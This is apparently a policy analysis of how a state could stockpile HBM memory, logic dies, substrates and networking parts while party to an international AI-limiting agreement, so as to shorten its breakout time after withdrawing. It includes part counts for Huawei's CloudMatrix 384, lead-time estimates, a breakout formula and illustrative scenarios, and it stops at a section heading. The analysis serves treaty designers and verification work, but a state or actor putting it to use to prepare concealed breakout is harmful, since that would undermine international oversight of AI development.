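# Stockpiling memory, substrates and networking parts before leaving an AI agreement

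## What breakout means and how chips become a training cluster

A state could build large AI systems sooner after leaving an international agreement that limits them if it stockpiled parts beforehand. While still a party, it would keep to the limits on training AI but collect memory, package substrates, networking equipment and other parts for AI hardware. After leaving, it would combine those parts with chips from its own factories and have a large computing system running sooner than a state with no stockpile. This is a problem mainly for the people who design and verify such agreements, because stockpiling parts doesn't break any limit on training.

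The agreements exist only as drafts. One of the fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Its central rule would limit training, the process in which a model learns from data, to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per run, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, could keep making chips for phones and computers. They could also make AI chips for permitted work such as running existing models, while inspectors tracked each new AI chip to a declared data center.

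Scher and colleagues also considered a harsher option, in which the parties would dismantle their AI chips and the supply chain behind them. A country that changed its mind might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They doubted that the longer delay was worth losing the chips' uses, and relied on tracking and inspection instead. That choice creates the stockpiling problem, because a state with running fabs and a market in parts can prepare to leave the agreement without training anything.

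A party might then withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also assumes a cap on training compute and includes a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after a notice period, during which the limits still apply. After that period, the state could switch its fabs to making accelerators, which are finished, packaged AI chips. Commercial practice suggests that fabs can switch. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), AI companies long obtained more wafers by outbidding smartphone makers for production slots, and in March 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, moved manufacturing capacity from an older model to a newer one when sales to China stalled. A withdrawing government would need a finished design but not a new fab, which takes two to four years to build.

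Breakout is a state's attempt to build the capability that an agreement limited, after leaving or breaking that agreement. Breakout time is the time from withdrawal to a working AI training cluster of a stated size. Scher and colleagues use both terms more broadly and measure breakout time until somebody succeeds in creating superintelligence, which depends on algorithms and luck as well as hardware. A working cluster is a narrower endpoint, and an engineer can estimate when a state will reach it.

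Existing proposals already rely on estimates of this sort. Finke recommends a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long (the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build takes 12 months). But Finke assumes that the country already has the chips and is just starting construction. A withdrawing state that still has to make its accelerators starts further behind, and a stockpile of parts would reduce that disadvantage.

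Hardware that accumulates during an agreement shortens the time other parties have to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between the United States and China in which one side advances in secret. In its worked example, the lagging country needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later, because installed computing power has kept growing. Cooperation stops being worth its monitoring costs once the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. The inputs are scenario assumptions, and the model covers secret advances rather than open withdrawal, but the same mechanism applies to both. Stockpiled parts add to the growth, and a count of installed chips would miss them.

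*Plan A* is a proposal for a US–China deal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate of about 50% that an international slowdown would collapse or seriously degrade within ten years, compared with roughly 20% for a secret project overtaking the deal. These are personal judgments, but they suggest that open collapse deserves at least as much attention as cheating.

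### From a wafer to a cluster

A cluster is a set of accelerators networked so that they can train one model. Epoch AI, a research group that analyzed the output of the Chinese chip designer Huawei in 2026, says frontier models need tens of thousands of accelerators. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from a policy institute, divides AI chip production into design, fabrication and packaging, followed by assembly into servers and racks. Design can be finished long before withdrawal from the agreement, so the physical steps start with fabrication.

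Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator is a good example because its production route is public. At a fab near Phoenix, Arizona, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints the circuits of many logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, onto each wafer. Manufacturing limits keep a single die to about 850 square millimeters, so Blackwell uses two. Epoch AI's supply estimates assume 12 weeks for logic fabrication and 8 for packaging and memory.

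Some dies on every wafer are defective, and large dies are more likely to have flaws than small ones. Manufacturers test dies before packaging them, because a bad die would waste the expensive memory packaged with it. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis describes packaging as starting from "known good" dies, meaning ones that have passed testing.

The wafers then travel about 7,000 miles from Arizona to Taiwan, which has all of TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. The packaging plant cuts out the dies and places two of them, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. HBM consists of vertically stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Because it sits next to the logic die, it can supply data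 much faster than memory elsewhere on a circuit board, and without that supply the arithmetic units would be idle. The plant completes the accelerator by bonding the loaded interposer to a substrate, the layered board that connects the silicon to the circuit board underneath.

One accelerator cannot train a frontier model. Assemblers mount accelerators in trays with ordinary processors and network cards, then fit the trays into racks. Foxconn and Wistron are preparing plants in Texas for this work. Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 accelerators in one fast network, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 weaker ones across 16 racks. Switches and optical links connect the racks to each other. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* also lists storage, cooling, power delivery and the building among the other parts of a working system.

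With the methods of 2025, training needs much more bandwidth between chips than running a finished model does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that low-bandwidth cables could confine permitted chips to running models. If an agreement relied on that restriction, a withdrawing state that had stockpiled fast switches and cables could start converting its existing accelerators to training.

### What can happen at the same time

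Each logic die must be fabricated, tested, packaged, assembled into a server and installed, in that order. Most of the other work can happen at the same time. Memory makers can stack HBM while the logic wafer is still in the fab, other firms can make substrates and switches, and builders can put up the data center. Everything comes together with the die at packaging, rack assembly and installation in the data hall, and each of these steps has to wait until everything it needs is ready.

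So a stored part does not automatically save time. Stored HBM gains a state little if its memory plants can produce enough during the weeks its wafers spend in the fab. If they cannot, finished dies pile up for lack of HBM, which becomes the binding input, the part that limits how many accelerators the state can finish. Each additional set of HBM stacks then allows one more accelerator.

The input that most limits AI chip production has changed several times in a few years. CNAS names packaging as the constraint in 2023, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* says packaging was again the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. By 2026, logic wafers and memory were the tighter constraints. A government stockpiling parts years ahead would have to guess which ones it would later lack, and if it guessed wrong, it would be left with parts it could have bought or made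 anyway.

### Why parts matter when inspectors track accelerators

Verification proposals focus on the finished chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them and concluded that tracking each new AI chip from fabrication to installation is feasible today, mostly because so few companies make advanced logic chips, HBM and the packages that combine them. Accelerators are also convenient to count because each costs tens of thousands of dollars and, as Scher and colleagues note, has a large HBM capacity and specialized circuits that distinguish it from a phone chip.

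Inspectors can infer less from parts than from finished AI chips, because ordinary data centers also use switches and optical links, and many non-AI processors sit on similar substrates. HBM is more specialized, so an inspector who finds a stack will have a fair idea of its purpose, but it is hard to judge whether a site holds too much. A plant that packages permitted accelerators needs HBM in stock, and a buyer worried about shortages has commercial reasons to hold extra. During the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, customers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough. A surplus is therefore weak evidence of a plan to withdraw. How much the treaty can reduce this problem depends on its text, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would at least begin monitoring at the fabrication of HBM and logic chips.

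What the state stores strongly affects both how fast it could break out and how visible its preparations are. Finished accelerators would be quickest to use, since only assembly, networking and installation remain, but they are also what inspectors count. Such a store could also be open and agreed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* proposes "cold storage" stashes of computing hardware, sized to reflect the balance of power before the deal, to which both sides would return if it failed.

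A store of finished but unpackaged logic dies, known as a die bank, would let a state skip the months of fabrication and go straight to packaging. But a fab must have made those dies while the agreement was in force, when monitors could have counted the wafers, and the state would still need memory to make the dies usable.

A stockpile of HBM, substrates and networking equipment contains no computing power. The state would still have to fabricate its logic wafers after withdrawal, so the stockpile can bring the first new accelerator forward only by the time the finished dies would otherwise have spent waiting for parts. Its main effect comes afterwards, when every good die leaving the fab can be packaged without waiting for memory or a substrate. A state that also held a die bank would avoid both the fabrication delay and the wait for parts.

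### Which states would need to store most

Any party with access to fabs, including the United States and China, could prepare this way. How much it would need to stockpile depends heavily on whether it has its own source of HBM. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip and points out that manufacturers make it separately from the processor, which is why a government can restrict HBM exports without restricting processors. For the same reason, an importer can stockpile HBM separately.

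South Korea, home to SK hynix and Samsung, would need to store the least memory. Micron is a US company, but it makes its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. Tom's Hardware found no plant in the United States that makes or packages HBM, though SK hynix plans to start mass production at a packaging plant in Indiana in the second half of 2028. If the United States withdrew against its allies' wishes, it might therefore run short of memory, whereas withdrawing with their support would hardly affect its supply.

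China has its own HBM makers, CXMT and XMC, but their output was small at the start of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese-made HBM, could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output of computing power through 2028. It also expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. That growth would reduce China's need to stockpile foreign HBM. A state with no HBM maker would have to store every stack it meant to use or accept slower memory. It could not quickly make up a shortage after leaving, because new memory fabs take years to build and HBM uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM.

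No state has left an agreement of this kind, so nobody has timed a breakout. We can instead use engineering and market data on quantities and lead times to calculate how much time a given store would save. The closest real case is China's purchase of foreign memory before US export controls took effect in December 2024. Trade reports, teardowns of Huawei's chips and later production figures help document it. The parallel is imperfect because the buyers were racing another government's deadline and no treaty inspectors were watching. Some states chose their own moment to leave earlier arms agreements, though what they stored was not AI hardware. The draft AI agreements show what inspectors might be allowed to count.

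## How many parts a cluster needs, how long they take to make and how long they keep

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a good system for counting parts because its designers have published the layout. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 384 Ascend accelerators in 48 servers. Each accelerator contains two identical logic dies and eight memory stacks and needs one substrate, so each system needs 768 logic dies, 3,072 memory stacks and 384 substrates.

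The network adds 448 switch chips. Of these, 336 are on the server boards, seven per server, and the other 112 are in separate racks and connect the servers to each other. The total does not include the switches that connect one CloudMatrix system to another. Each server also has one network card that links it to the rest of the data center. The accelerators don't need separate cards to reach other CloudMatrix systems, because Huawei built that interface into each logic die.

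Much of the data between servers travels over optical fiber, with a transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, counted 6,912 transceivers in one system of 384 accelerators, or 18 per accelerator. Their subtitle gives 14 per chip, or 5,376 in total, which probably leaves out the transceivers that connect the system to others.

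A frontier training cluster would need many of these systems. Patel and colleagues rate one at 300 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, about the same as 300 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators from 2022. A hundred systems would therefore have about the same rated performance as 30,000 H100s.

| Part | Per accelerator | Per CloudMatrix 384 | Per 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2 | 768 | 76,800 |
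| HBM stacks | 8 | 3,072 | 307,200 |
| Accelerator substrates | 1 | 384 | 38,400 |
| Optical transceivers | 18 | 6,912 | 691,200 |
| Switch chips | 1.2 | 448 | 44,800 |
| Network cards | 0.125 | 48 | 4,800 |

A state would have to store more than this, because some packages fail and their memory is usually lost. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work, while AI Frontiers assumes 70%. At 80%, each working accelerator requires an average of ten stacks and two and a half dies, and a hundred systems need 384,000 stacks. At 70%, they need about 439,000. SemiAnalysis estimates how many Ascend 910C accelerators a stockpile can supply by dividing the number of stacks by eight, which leaves no allowance for these losses.

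The counts also change with the design. Nvidia's Blackwell matches the 910C in dies and memory stacks, but Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT has only four stacks. Nvidia's NVL72 uses copper cables inside the rack, so it needs optical transceivers only for traffic that leaves the rack. A government short of transceivers could build smaller copper-linked groups, though this would somewhat limit how it could divide the training work.

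### Memory

HBM probably takes longer to make than anything else in the table. TrendForce (2024), a market research firm, estimated that production takes more than six months from wafer start to final packaging. That is one and a half to two months longer than for DDR5, the standard memory in recent servers and PCs.

Stacking accounts for much of the difference. Hsu (2025) described the steps in a conference presentation that drew on information from SK hynix. The manufacturer etches vertical holes into the silicon, fills them with copper and adds solder bumps to the front of the wafer. It then bonds the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds it thin from behind and adds bumps to the back. Finally, it removes the carrier, stacks the dies and seals them in molding compound. One common method presses and heats each layer separately, which takes even longer. TrendForce estimated that the share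 of usable parts at the end is 20–30% lower than for DDR5.

In its model of Huawei's production, Epoch AI allows five months from the start of an HBM wafer to a finished accelerator. That is shorter than TrendForce's figure, even though it also covers packaging the memory with the logic. Both figures are analysts' estimates rather than manufacturers' schedules, and the choice between them matters when output is rising fast. Epoch AI found that the five-month lag, together with treating yearly capacity figures as year-end levels, cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese-made HBM by a factor of four.

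If TrendForce's estimate is closer to the truth, a state that started its logic and memory wafers on the same day would have finished logic dies after about 12 weeks but would wait at least another 14 for new memory. A country with working HBM plants would already have stacks partway through production, so the full wait would apply only to output beyond what those plants were already making.

Adding to that output is slow. SemiAnalysis says the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM is the tools that make the vertical connections. These connections also take up space on the die. SK hynix fits 85% more bits into a square millimeter of its DDR4 than of its HBM3. China's CXMT had the capacity to start about 250,000 DRAM wafers a month in September 2025, but it had not yet installed the tools to convert its standard lines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and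 colleagues, 2025), which reports this, forecasts that CXMT will make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026.

How much that limits a state depends on whether it wants to build one training cluster or supply an industry. At two million stacks a year, allowing for packaging losses, it would take about ten weeks to equip a hundred CloudMatrix systems and five years to equip a million accelerators. CXMT might make more than two million stacks, since AI Frontiers guessed that China as a whole would make about 7 million in 2026, though it called its estimate highly uncertain.

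Outside China, HBM supply is concentrated in three companies. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers. TrendForce (2025) expected them to dominate HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

A state without enough HBM could use ordinary low-power DRAM, as Huawei probably did in its Ascend 950PR. That accelerator has 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as the 910C, but half the bandwidth. Huawei designed it for the stage of running a model that depends least on bandwidth. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for leading language models that rely on modern reinforcement learning. So a state planning a training cluster has good reason to store HBM rather than count on a substitute.

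### Logic dies and substrates

A die bank for one cluster would be small. Epoch AI puts each 910C logic die at about 665 square millimeters, and roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer. How many of them work depends on the density of defects. In Epoch AI's example, a process that makes 70% good dies for a phone chip of 137 square millimeters would make only 12% good dies at 800 square millimeters. By the same rule, about 18% of 910C dies would be good, or 14 per wafer.

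At that rate, a hundred systems would need about 6,800 wafers, including dies lost in packaging. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would have advanced capacity of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. The stockpile would therefore take about 15% of one month's capacity. The 70% starting yield is an assumption, but at half that yield the stockpile would still take less than a third of a month's capacity.

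A state with capacity on SMIC's scale could thus make the same dies after withdrawal without much strain, so for a single cluster a bank of dies would save it only the fabrication time. A country that relied on TSMC, the other important source of large AI dies, might lose access altogether after leaving an agreement. The size of its bank would then also limit how many accelerators the country could finish.

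Huawei has shown that a die bank can work at scale. Patel and colleagues report that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC and relied on them through 2024 and 2025. The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two, so Huawei could wait to choose between the products until packaging, when it knew how much memory it had. Companies often keep unpackaged dies for this flexibility, so a treaty inspector would have to expect some at any large chip company.

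Substrates can be made in less advanced factories than logic dies or HBM. Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan are among the main makers. The switch chips and ordinary processors in a cluster also need substrates, in other sizes. Each substrate has to match the size of its package and the pattern of contacts on the silicon above it, so substrates stockpiled for one accelerator will seldom fit another.

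The accelerator's design would be final well before withdrawal, so the government could order more substrates on the day it left. It would not need the first ones until the logic wafers came out of the fab about 12 weeks later. A stockpile of substrates would bring forward the first accelerator only if delivery took longer than those 12 weeks or foreign makers stopped selling. It would matter more to a state with a die bank, which would not have to wait for the wafers.

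### Networking parts

Assemblers don't need switches, transceivers and network cards until they install the finished accelerators, about 20 weeks after wafer production starts if fabrication and packaging take as long as Epoch AI assumes.

Switch chips are the most likely to miss that deadline. They are logic chips, so they need a fab and a packaging line, and in a closed-off economy they would compete with accelerators for wafers. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has TSMC make its switch chips and is also stockpiling them. They argue that if SMIC had to make the networking chips instead, it would have noticeably fewer wafers for Ascend dies. A stockpile of switch chips would therefore save fab capacity as well as waiting time.

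CloudMatrix's networking parts are also hard to reuse elsewhere. The system runs on Huawei's own protocol, Unified Bus, and its layout depends on the number of ports per chip. Zuo and colleagues describe second-tier switch chips with 48 ports, one for each server. Switches from leading suppliers such as Broadcom and Nvidia could not replace these chips. Huawei's next system joins up to 8,192 accelerators in a different arrangement, so the number of parts it needs will not be a simple multiple of CloudMatrix's.

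Optical transceivers are closer to a commodity, since a module built to a common speed and connector will often work in equipment from several companies. The modules in CloudMatrix are somewhat less interchangeable, because they omit a signal-processing chip and so depend more on the switch at each end. China should find transceivers easy to obtain, as two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, are among the largest makers. Patel and colleagues also count domestic networking production among the country's strengths. The number needed could still cause trouble, because a hundred CloudMatrix systems use almost 700,000 transceivers, plus spares.

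Network cards are unlikely to delay a CloudMatrix cluster, which needs only one per server. The card, Huawei's own Qingtian model, also runs the software that sets up and manages the server. Other designs use far more cards. Nvidia's systems generally send traffic between racks through separate network cards, often one for each accelerator, so a state planning to build that kind of cluster would have to count them as carefully as its switches.

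### How long a store stays useful

The silicon in a stored die hardly changes, but the metal contacts on its surface can oxidize or corrode, so companies keep bare dies and wafers in dry nitrogen or sealed packs. In HBM stacks and packaged switch chips, the plastics that seal the parts and fill the gaps between their layers absorb moisture from the air. If a plant heats a damp part quickly to solder it, the expanding vapor can crack it. Sealed bags with a drying agent prevent most of this, and a plant can dry a damp part by baking it. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, publishes rules for handling moisture-sensitive parts and guidance on storing wafers and dies for long periods.

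Experience in China suggests that parts can be stored for about a year and still work. Huawei bought memory stacks from Samsung before the end of 2024 and used them in accelerators it made during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it will use the last of them in 2026. Huawei has also been using stockpiled TSMC dies, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the supply to last up to nine more months. This doesn't show whether parts would keep for a decade, which an agreement might require.

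Substrates probably keep less well. They are made of resin, glass fiber and copper, so they absorb moisture and may warp. Their surfaces can also tarnish, which makes them harder to solder. Dry storage could slow all of these processes. Transceivers and network cards are finished products that need little beyond protection from dust, damp and static electricity, and the lasers in transceivers wear mainly while they are running.

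Obsolescence is a greater problem than decay for most of these parts. TrendForce cites an executive at the test-equipment maker Advantest who said a new generation of HBM now arrives every two to two and a half years, compared with every four to five in the past. Over a ten-year agreement, a stockpile could fall four or five generations behind.

An old memory stack does not fit a new accelerator. TrendForce reports that HBM3 and HBM3E exchange data with the logic die over 1,024 connections, while HBM4 uses 2,048. The circuits along the logic die's edge and the wires in the interposer must match the stack's connections. Even when the interface matches, the stack may have the wrong capacity or speed. Huawei, for example, had memory that suited its 910C but not its newer 950DT.

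Customization will further limit which accelerators can use a given memory stack. Samsung is reportedly developing HBM4 for accelerators designed by Microsoft and Meta, and Nvidia plans memory whose bottom layer does some of the logic die's work. Such a stack would be hard to use in another company's product. That makes it riskier to store, and it gives an inspector better evidence of what its owner means to build.

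Old parts remain useful with each other. A state that stored HBM2E and kept the ability to make 910C dies could keep producing 910Cs for as long as both lasted. These would be well behind the newest accelerators, but according to AI Frontiers their memory bandwidth is comparable to an H100's, and companies trained frontier models on H100s. It therefore makes sense to store memory, substrates and switch chips for the same design, together with the dies or a fab that can still make them.

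A government could also avoid the problem by rotating its stock. A plant that packages accelerators for permitted uses could take the oldest stacks first and replace them with new ones. This would keep the stockpile current at little extra cost, and only its size relative to the plant's output would look unusual.

### Buying memory during a shortage

In late 2026 a new buyer would wait much longer for HBM than the roughly six months it takes to make. S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron had assigned its entire 2026 HBM supply by the end of 2025. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said memory makers had finished much of the negotiation over 2027 by August 2026. In October, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that SK hynix had sold more than half its capacity for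 both 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements and expected that the shortage could last through 2030.

Prices are also rising. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who say HBM could cost more than twice as much that year. But price would do little to stop a government that wants one cluster. AI Frontiers valued 7 million Samsung stacks at just over $1 billion, or about $140 each, and Epoch AI used a deliberately low price of $15 per gigabyte, or $240 for a 16-gigabyte stack. At those prices, the memory for a hundred CloudMatrix systems would have cost between $55 million and $92 million. Even if prices rose eightfold, it would cost less than $750 million.

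Availability is the harder limit, especially for large stockpiles. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 using 52% of the world's HBM. If each has eight stacks, the world produces roughly 90 million stacks a year. The 384,000 needed for a hundred CloudMatrix systems would be about 0.4% of that, small enough to go unnoticed among ordinary orders. Memory for a million accelerators would be around 11%. In a tight market, at least one of the three main HBM makers would know about a purchase that large, and it would probably take supply from another customer, who would complain.

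The new contracts also leave a better record. Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reports that Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, and Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, describes terms of three to five years. Micron's contracts set both a minimum and a maximum price, according to Fortune (2026). Sellers so bound know years ahead who is supposed to receive what. Inspectors could learn much from these contracts if an AI agreement gave them access, though a buyer's name doesn't prove where the memory ends up.

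However, a buyer can easily explain a large order as a precaution, as in the shortage after the pandemic. If the memory makers' forecasts are right, this will stay true until 2028 or 2030.

An agreement that limited training might also end the shortage. AI companies would need fewer new accelerators, and memory makers would be left with plants built for higher demand. The Bank of Korea estimated in October 2026 that a cut in spending by large US technology companies could reduce South Korea's exports by as much as $100 billion, as Ganglani notes. HBM could become cheap and easy to buy just as the limits took effect. Some companies would accumulate a surplus unintentionally, because their contracts would oblige them to keep taking memory for accelerators they no longer planned to build. Treaty designers would be unwise to count on the 2026 shortage to keep stockpiles small.

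### Which parts are worth storing

The table ranks the parts for a state like China in 2026, which has its own logic fabs but little HBM production. For South Korea, memory would rank well below logic dies. The estimates for memory and logic are based on published production times. The other four parts are ranked by when assemblers need them and who can make them, and measured delivery times could change their order.

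| Rank | Part | Time a store could save | How well it keeps | Fit to one design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HBM stacks | About ten weeks of CXMT's expected 2026 output for 100 systems; years of it for a million accelerators | At least a year in practice if dry; out of date after two or three years | Close: interface, capacity and speed must match |
| 2 | Logic dies | About 12 weeks, if memory and substrates are ready | Well in dry storage; Huawei used its bank over about two years | Very close, though one die may serve two related products |
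| 3 | Switch chips | Any wait beyond 20 weeks, plus the fab capacity to make them | Well if dry | Close: tied to one protocol and layout |
| 4 | Substrates | Any wait beyond 12 weeks; more with a die bank | Probably less well, because of moisture, warping and tarnish | Very close: made for one package |
| 5 | Optical transceivers | Little for China; more for an importer that loses its suppliers | Well | Loose for common types |
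| 6 | Network cards | Little for CloudMatrix; more for designs with a card per accelerator | Well | Moderate: depends on the server and its software |

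## Calculating how much time a stockpile saves

How much time a stored part saves depends on the supply of every other part. A simple formula takes this into account. It gives the number of accelerators finished by month *t* after withdrawal:

**Accelerators finished = y × the smallest, over all inputs, of [S + r × max(0, t − p − L)] / a**

For each input, *S* is the number in stock on the day of withdrawal, *r* is the new supply per month, *L* is the number of months before that supply begins, and *a* is the number of parts in each package. Packaging takes *p* months, and a fraction *y* of the packages work.

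An accelerator finished in month *t* must have entered packaging *p* months earlier, so parts that arrive after month *t − p* are too late. By that month, new parts have been arriving for *t − p − L* months, or not at all if that number is negative. Adding these parts to the store gives the total available, and dividing the total by *a* gives the number of packages they could fill. The binding input is the one that could fill the fewest packages. Nothing is finished before month *p*, however large the stores are.

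The packaging plant sets another limit. If it can start *K* packages a month, it can finish at most *y × K × (t − p)* working accelerators by month *t*. The plant can't make up for idle months, so if the first complete set of parts arrives in month 3, this count must also start then.

### An illustrative breakout

Suppose a state wants 100,000 accelerators, each with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, like Huawei's 910C. The supply rates here are illustrative and don't describe any real country. If 80% of packages work, the state must start 125,000 packages, which takes 250,000 dies and 1 million stacks.

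New dies start arriving after 3 months, at 50,000 a month. New stacks start arriving after 6 months, at 200,000 a month. Each of these flows is enough for 25,000 packages a month. Packaging takes one month, and the plant can start up to 40,000 packages a month. All other parts are plentiful.

Without a stockpile, the last dies arrive in month 8 and the last memory in month 11. Packaging adds a month, so the state reaches its target in month 12. When the first new memory stacks arrive, the state already has 150,000 dies that need them.

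If the state has stockpiled enough HBM, it can package each die as it arrives. The supply of dies then limits production, and the state reaches its target in month 9.

| In store at withdrawal | First accelerators | Finished by month 6 | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 7 | 0 | Month 12 |
| 250,000 dies | Month 7 | 0 | Month 12 |
| 600,000 HBM stacks | Month 4 | 40,000 | Month 9 |
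| 1 million HBM stacks | Month 4 | 40,000 | Month 9 |
| 250,000 dies and 600,000 stacks | Month 1 | 60,000 | Month 9 |
| 250,000 dies and 1 million stacks | Month 1 | 100,000 | About month 4 |

A die bank alone saves no time, because the dies just wait longer for memory. If both dies and memory are fully stockpiled, the packaging plant becomes the limit. At 40,000 packages a month, the plant needs a little over three months to start 125,000 packages, and the last ones take another month to finish.

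The fifth row shows how much the time saved depends on the chosen target. A state with a full die bank and 600,000 stacks would reach 100,000 accelerators no sooner than a state with the stacks alone, but it would have 60,000 by about month 3, more than the 38,400 in a hundred CloudMatrix systems. An inspector who calculated only the date for 100,000 would miss these earlier accelerators, which pose most of the danger.

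### How much storage is useful

In the example, 600,000 stacks save as much time as a million. The stored memory only has to last from month 3, when dies begin to arrive, until month 6, when new memory does. This gives a simple rule:

**Useful stock = the difference in lead times × monthly use**

In this example, that is 3 months times 200,000 stacks a month, or 600,000 stacks. Up to that amount, every 200,000 stacks stored saves one month. The other 400,000 would help only if something went wrong, such as the memory plants starting late.

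The useful stock can't be larger than the whole project's needs. A hundred CloudMatrix systems would take 384,000 stacks at the same yield, and the state would have to store all of these stacks. It would then finish just before month 6 instead of just before month 9, again saving three months. As long as new memory arrives as fast as the dies use it, a store of HBM saves the difference in lead times, whatever the size of the target.

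The rule understates how large a stockpile is useful if memory arrives more slowly than that, because the stockpile must also cover the monthly shortfall. The general method is to subtract the new stacks that will arrive in time from the total requirement. If the supply of new stacks in the example fell to 100,000 a month, the state would need 17 months without a stockpile. With 800,000 stacks stockpiled, it would need only 200,000 new ones and would still finish in month 9. This would save eight months, or 13 if the target doubled.

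This slower rate is close to Huawei's position in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC can supply Huawei with enough HBM that year for about 240,000 Ascend 950DT accelerators. At four stacks per accelerator and a packaging yield of 80%, that is about 100,000 stacks a month. A country in this position would gain much more from stored memory than the difference in lead times suggests.

A die bank also increases the amount of HBM worth storing. Because the state no longer waits three months for dies, it can use memory from the first day, at up to 320,000 stacks a month if the packaging plant runs at full capacity. Six months at that rate would use more than the million stacks the project needs, so the full million becomes worth storing.

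Such a stockpile would look unusual next to ordinary business inventories. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains its estimates of the chip supply chain, reports that Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Its middle assumptions imply that about $1.4 billion of this was HBM for AI chips. Nvidia used about $24.3 billion of HBM in 2025, so it had roughly three weeks' supply. The 600,000 stacks in the example would last three months, about four times as long. But HBM was scarce in 2025, and Nvidia might have held more if it could have bought it.

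### Other lead times

The three-month saving comes from assuming that HBM takes three months longer than logic dies, but that gap is uncertain. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time and compares a state with no stockpile to one with as much HBM as it can use.

| Change to the example | Without stores | With enough HBM | Months saved | Useful HBM stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 9 | 3 | 600,000 |
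| Packaging takes 2 months | Month 13 | Month 10 | 3 | 600,000 |
| Dies take 4 months | Month 12 | Month 10 | 2 | 400,000 |
| HBM takes 4 months | Month 10 | Month 9 | 1 | 200,000 |
| HBM takes 3 months and packaging 2 | Month 10 | Month 10 | 0 | 0 |
| HBM arrives at 100,000 a month | Month 17 | Month 9 | 8 | 800,000 |
| Dies arrive at 280,000 a month | Month 12 | Month 7 | 5 | 975,000 |

One month for packaging is probably too short. Epoch AI assumes about eight weeks (range six to ten) for packaging, final assembly and testing. The longer packaging time delays every accelerator equally, so it doesn't change how much time the stored memory saves. Epoch AI also allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting up the logic wafers before packaging starts. If that takes four weeks, dies would take about four months in all, and stored memory would save two months rather than three.

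The HBM lead time matters more. The six-month figure is based on TrendForce's estimate for making the stacks. Epoch AI's model of Huawei's production uses five months, but that includes packaging. If packaging takes one of those months, HBM takes four and a stockpile saves one month. If packaging takes two, the memory and dies are ready at the same time and a stockpile saves nothing.

A state with HBM plants already running would also gain little from a stockpile. If the plants were making 200,000 suitable stacks a month on the day of withdrawal and the government reserved them all for its own project, it would have 600,000, the full useful stock, by the time the first new dies were ready, without having stored any beforehand.

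The example assumes a low logic supply for a country with China's capacity. In one scenario, Patel and colleagues allot at most 20,000 wafers a month at SMIC to Ascend dies. They conservatively estimate SMIC's total advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Even if each wafer yielded only 14 good 910C dies, 20,000 wafers would supply 280,000 dies a month. The extra dies would help only if the state had stored memory. It could then reach its target in month 7, limited by its packaging plant.

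The formula also assumes that each supply starts at full speed, which new production lines rarely do. If the output of new HBM rose steadily from zero to 200,000 stacks a month over four months, the state would lose 400,000 stacks during the ramp. Without a stockpile, it would finish in month 14 instead of month 12. A stockpile large enough to cover the ramp as well would save five months. For a state building up a young memory industry, the ramp could easily matter more than the difference between the two published lead times.

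Packaging yield affects the size of the project but not the time a stockpile saves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives yields of 95–99% for the more mature of TSMC's two main packaging methods. At 95%, the example would need about 842,000 stacks and would finish roughly three weeks sooner, with or without stored memory.

### Matched sets

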